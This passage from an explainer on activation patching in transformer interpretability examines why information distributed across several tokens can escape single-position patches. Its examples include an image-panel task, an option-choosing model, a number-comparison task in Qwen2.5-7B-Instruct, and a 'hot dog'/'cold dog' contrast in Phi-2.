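| M | the source's request, "star", which the model then looked up in the target's image |
| H | a pointer to panel 3, where the source's answer was |
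| F | the source's layout, in which the heart is in panel 1 |
| C | the source's letter |

The model answers 98.9% of such questions correctly without a patch, and the researchers kept only pairs where it answered both questions correctly. They report results on 500 pairs that they had not used to choose which attention heads to study. The 95% intervals on the main percentages are about ±3 points. The sample is large enough to estimate the averages, but all the questions have the same wording, so the exact layers may differ on other tasks.

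### A gap in the map

The map covers every text token, and only two of its columns show an effect. Rows refer to the state entering a layer.

| Layer | Shape token | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | request ("M") | no change |
| 20 | pointer ("H") in 36.1% of cases | no change in at least 99.6% |
| 23 to 29 | effect fades | pointer, with a peak of 78.6% at layer 24 |
| From 30 | no effect | source's letter ("C") in at least 95% |

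At first, the shape token's state carries the request. The paper's text gives layer 15 as the end of this stage, but the caption of the full map gives layer 19, so the change from request to pointer may be gradual. At the colon, the request and the layout account for at most 6.2% of answers at any layer, so the model has usually computed which panel to look at before that information reaches the colon.

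Seven tokens lie between the shape token and the colon: the question mark, five formatting tokens that mark the change of speaker, and the word "Answer". Patching any one of them never changes the answer. Gandikota and colleagues infer that the state travelling from the shape token to the colon is spread over several tokens.

The low peak at the shape token is a better reason than the blank columns to suspect that no single token carries the answer. The pointer reaches 78.6% at the colon, but no single layer of the shape token gives more than 36.1%. The blank columns don't establish this, because the columns for "gave the bag" in the John and Mary map are blank too, and there the information seems to go straight to the last token.

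### A pointer that is read while it is being written

The peak is low partly because of timing. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 attention heads in layers 15 to 21, which they call binding heads, that match the requested shape with the image and write the pointer at the shape token. Patching the outputs of all 16 together gives the pointer in 85.9% of cases, more than twice the rate of the best residual patch at the same token. Patching random heads from the same layers gives it in at most 0.1% of cases.

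This may be because the binding heads and relay heads overlap in layers. Five of the 16 binding heads are in layers 20 and 21. If the experimenter patches the state entering layer 20, these five heads still run on the target's image. The patched state specifies a star, and the target's star is in panel 4, so they may write a pointer to the wrong panel. Patching at layer 22 avoids this, but by then four of the 16 relay heads the researchers identified, which carry the pointer to the colon, have already read the shape token, so there is no layer where the token's state is complete and no relay head has read it.

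Patching the head outputs avoids both problems because it replaces each part of the pointer as the model writes it, so every later component that reads the pointer gets the source's version.

### Evidence that several tokens share the state

Timing doesn't account for everything. Gandikota and colleagues also let the relay heads at the colon take their values from the source run, while their attention weights stayed the same. They varied which tokens the source's values came from:

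| Tokens with the source's values | Pointer carried over |
|---|---|
| Shape token only | 47.3% |
| Question mark only | 9.9% |
| Any other single token | at most 0.2% |
| Shape token and all tokens between it and the colon | 87.5% |

The scores for single tokens add up to less than 60%, so in more than a quarter of the cases the answer changes only when several tokens are patched with the source's values together. Some of this could come from the scoring, since two tokens that each move the model halfway to "H" would score 0% separately and 100% together.

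Stronger evidence comes from blocking attention in an ordinary run, without copying anything from another prompt:

| Tokens that can't attend to the shape token | Answer still correct |
|---|---|
| Colon | 99.7% |
| Tokens between the shape token and the colon | 90.6% |
| All of these | 25.3% |

With four letters in the image, 25.3% is about chance. The information can therefore reach the colon directly or through the tokens in between, and either route is usually enough. This also explains the blank columns, since patching one of the tokens in between leaves the target's own information at the shape token and in the remaining tokens, as in the toy OR model.

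The blocking experiment doesn't show what the tokens in between hold. They might receive only the word "star", with the panel then located at those tokens. Gandikota and colleagues tested this with a run in which they replaced only the binding heads' outputs at the shape token. The question in that run still asked for the heart, so any change in later tokens had to come from the new pointer. When the relay heads of an unpatched run took their values from this run, the pointer carried over in 89.0% of cases. The main text says these values came from the shape token alone, but the appendix compares the figure with the 87.5% above, which includes the later tokens. It seems more likely that the later tokens were included, since the source's values at the shape token alone gave only 47.3%.

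The tokens in between can also hold the letter. At the colon, 32 "gaze heads" normally use the pointer to read the letter from the image. Blocking these heads from the image leaves 88.2% of answers correct, blocking the tokens in between leaves 96.4%, and blocking both leaves 2.6%. The tokens in between evidently also get the letter from the image, although their columns on the map are blank at every layer.

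A backup source of information can hide most of a patch's effect, as happens in a version of the task with several answers. The model lists the letters of all matching panels from left to right, and at each comma it must track its place in the list. Gandikota and colleagues replaced what the comma token reads from the last letter written with values from another run. This changed the next letter in only 17.0% of cases when the comma token could also find that letter in the image. When only the gaze heads could read the image, the same replacement changed the answer in 99.0% of cases.

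### Patching groups of tokens

When no single position in a layer restores the answer, patching several positions in that layer together addresses the gap directly. The task should determine which positions are grouped, because patching every position in the layer always restores the answer in full.

Sometimes the prompt suggests which tokens to patch together. In another version of the image task, the question names both a colour and a shape, as in "the red star". Patching the binding heads' outputs at the shape word transfers the pointer in 72.4% of cases, patching them at the colour word does so in 23.8%, and patching them at both words does so in 93.8%. The combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that each word contributes part of the pointer.

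*Deneb-Vritra* applies the same idea to whole hidden states. It studies Laya, a 28-layer model with 421 million parameters that chooses between options described in its input. Each option has a name and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from that marker's final state. Every token in Laya can attend in both directions, so a marker's state can include information from the name that follows it.

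In the corrupted input, the researchers moved each name to the next option's description. For example, the description of the billing department might now carry the name "technical". The right option is the one with the correct description. A version of Laya that they had fine-tuned chose it for 90.3% of the 320 test questions with the original names, but only 26.6% after the swap. They then copied clean states into the swapped run, one group of tokens and one layer at a time, and measured how much each patch restored the right option's lead over its best competitor.

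The researchers split the questions into two halves of 160 with different sets of options. The table shows both halves. Layers are counted from 0, and states are taken after the layer.

| Restored tokens | Half | Layer 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | A | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | A | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names, markers and descriptions | A | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
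| Names | B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Markers | B | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names, markers and descriptions | B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The information moves from the names to the markers across the layers. Half B has a dip at layer 16, where restoring the names alone gives 0.66 and restoring the markers alone gives 0.70. Restoring the whole group gives 0.99, so the clean information is divided between the two sets of tokens at that layer. Half A has no comparable dip, because restoring the markers already gives 0.90 at layer 16.

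The two separate recoveries at layer 16 add up to 1.36 in half B, which suggests that the names and the markers can partly replace each other. The markers attend to the names in several layers, mainly 14 to 19, so clean names restored after layer 16 can still influence the later of these layers, while clean markers already contain what the earlier ones collected. Blocking attention from the markers to their own names in layers 14 to 17 cut the rate at which the model followed the misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%, and no single layer had as large an effect. Accuracy with the original names hardly changed.

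High recovery for the whole group is not very surprising, because the inputs differ only in the names, and the group includes both the tokens where the difference begins and those where it ends up. The more useful finding is that restoring the text or the question, which are outside the group, recovers almost nothing at any layer, so neither seems to carry the difference between those tokens. Restoring the descriptions, which are in the group, also recovers almost nothing, so the names and the markers probably account for nearly all of the group's effect.

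The experiment patches a whole role at a time, such as all the names in the input, so the results can't show how the information is divided between individual tokens. Names that differ in token length between the runs stayed unpatched, which may be why the group's score falls short of 1 in the early layers. All the questions are synthetic, and the researchers tested only this kind of model. The results also contradicted their prediction that the model reads the names in its first eight layers.

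### Restoring a head together with the state beneath it

In the image task, patching many heads worked better than patching one hidden state. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* describes a case in which patching one head has almost no effect until the experimenter also restores the state that the head writes into.

The study uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The corrupted prompt replaces the larger number with one smaller than the other, as in "12 and 61", so the answer changes from 99 to 61. A successful patch makes the corrupted run answer 12, because it transfers the information that the first number is larger and the model then copies whichever number is in that position. The researchers scored patches on 400 examples and used 128 others to find directions in the hidden states. All the numbers have two digits, and the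 model answers every such comparison correctly without a patch.

Head 14 in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the last token of the second, where the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 compare the two. To find this head, the researchers swapped one head's output at a time. They report that a single head's output has almost no effect in a corrupted state, so they also restored the state after layer 13 at the same token. For prompts with three numbers they restored the whole state, and for prompts with two they restored only the direction that represents the second number. They also measured the effect of restoring this state alone to find how much the head adds.

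The table shows how often the patched model gives the first digit of the expected answer when only the first number differs between the prompts.

| Restored | Success |
|---|---|
| State after layer 13 at the first number | 7.2% |
| State after layer 13 at the second number | 0% |
| One direction in head 14's output | 46.0% |
| The same direction in the full state, after layer 14's attention | 71.0% |
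| Head 14's direction and the second number's direction | 67.5% |
| State after layer 14 at the second number | 82.5% |

After layer 13, restoring either number's token alone does not reliably change the answer, but one layer later, restoring the second number's token does. The most likely explanation is that the second number's token already contains some information about the first number. Restoring only the first number's token gives head 14 clean input, but the head adds its output to a state that still reflects 12. Restoring only the second number's token cleans that state, but head 14 still reads 12 from the first number's token.

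The next MLP takes in the whole sum, not the output of one head. In simplified form, its input at the second number's token is

$$h^{(13)} + a_{\text{head 14}} + a_{\text{other heads}}.$$

A patch of head 14 replaces only the middle term. Suppose the state and the head each contribute +2 to "the first number is larger" in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and the other heads contribute nothing. Restoring either one alone gives 0, a tie, so the answer changes only when both are restored, which gives +4. The MLP can further reduce the effect of a single patch. Some neurons in layer 14 respond only to certain ranges of the two numbers, so a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs may activate none of the neurons needed.

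A residual patch after layer 14 avoids such mixtures because it replaces the sum and the MLP's output together.

The table supports this account in two ways. Patching the direction in the full state works better than patching it in head 14's output alone (71.0% vs. 46.0%), so other components must also write information about the first number along that direction. A direction trained at the second number's token after layer 13 partly represented which number was larger, so the comparison seems to have begun by that layer.

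The 46.0% fits poorly with the statement that a single head does almost nothing. But the researchers trained this direction to change the answer, and as with the weekday directions, patching a trained direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. This is clearer at the first number's token, where patching a trained direction changes the answer in 94.0% of cases, but patching the whole state does so in only 7.2%.

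The scoring also hides that different digits of the answer can come from different tokens. This model reads numbers digit by digit, and the patch covers only a number's last digit. When the second number differs between the prompts, restoring its state after layer 14 gives the right first digit in 98.5% of cases, but the right whole number in only 11.5%. With 55 and 70 as the clean numbers and 55 and 33 as the corrupted ones, the patched model answers 30, taking the 3 from the corrupted prompt's 33 and the 0 from the clean prompt's 70.

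### Two conditions in one state

An answer can depend on two conditions without leaving a gap in the residual map if both conditions are in the same hidden state. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The first prompt leads to a continuation about food and the second to one about an animal.

In the hot-dog prompt, replacing the state at "dog" after layer 2 lowers the probability of a food word from 0.16 to 0, but by layer 20 it lowers it only to 0.13. Replacing the state at "was" has no effect after layer 2 but removes the food reading by layer 20. The effect therefore moves from "dog" to "was", much as in the John and Mary map.

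Tuomi then separated two directions within the state at "was", one for being edible and one for being a pet. At layer 20, moving the cold-dog state along the edible direction gave food words a share of 0.03 against animal words, and moving it along the pet direction gave 0.01. Moving it along both gave 0.98. A residual patch copies both directions, so its map has a single strong column, even though patching either direction alone would have almost no effect. Tuomi tested only one pair of prompts here, and the two directions overlap somewhat, so the exact split is uncertain.
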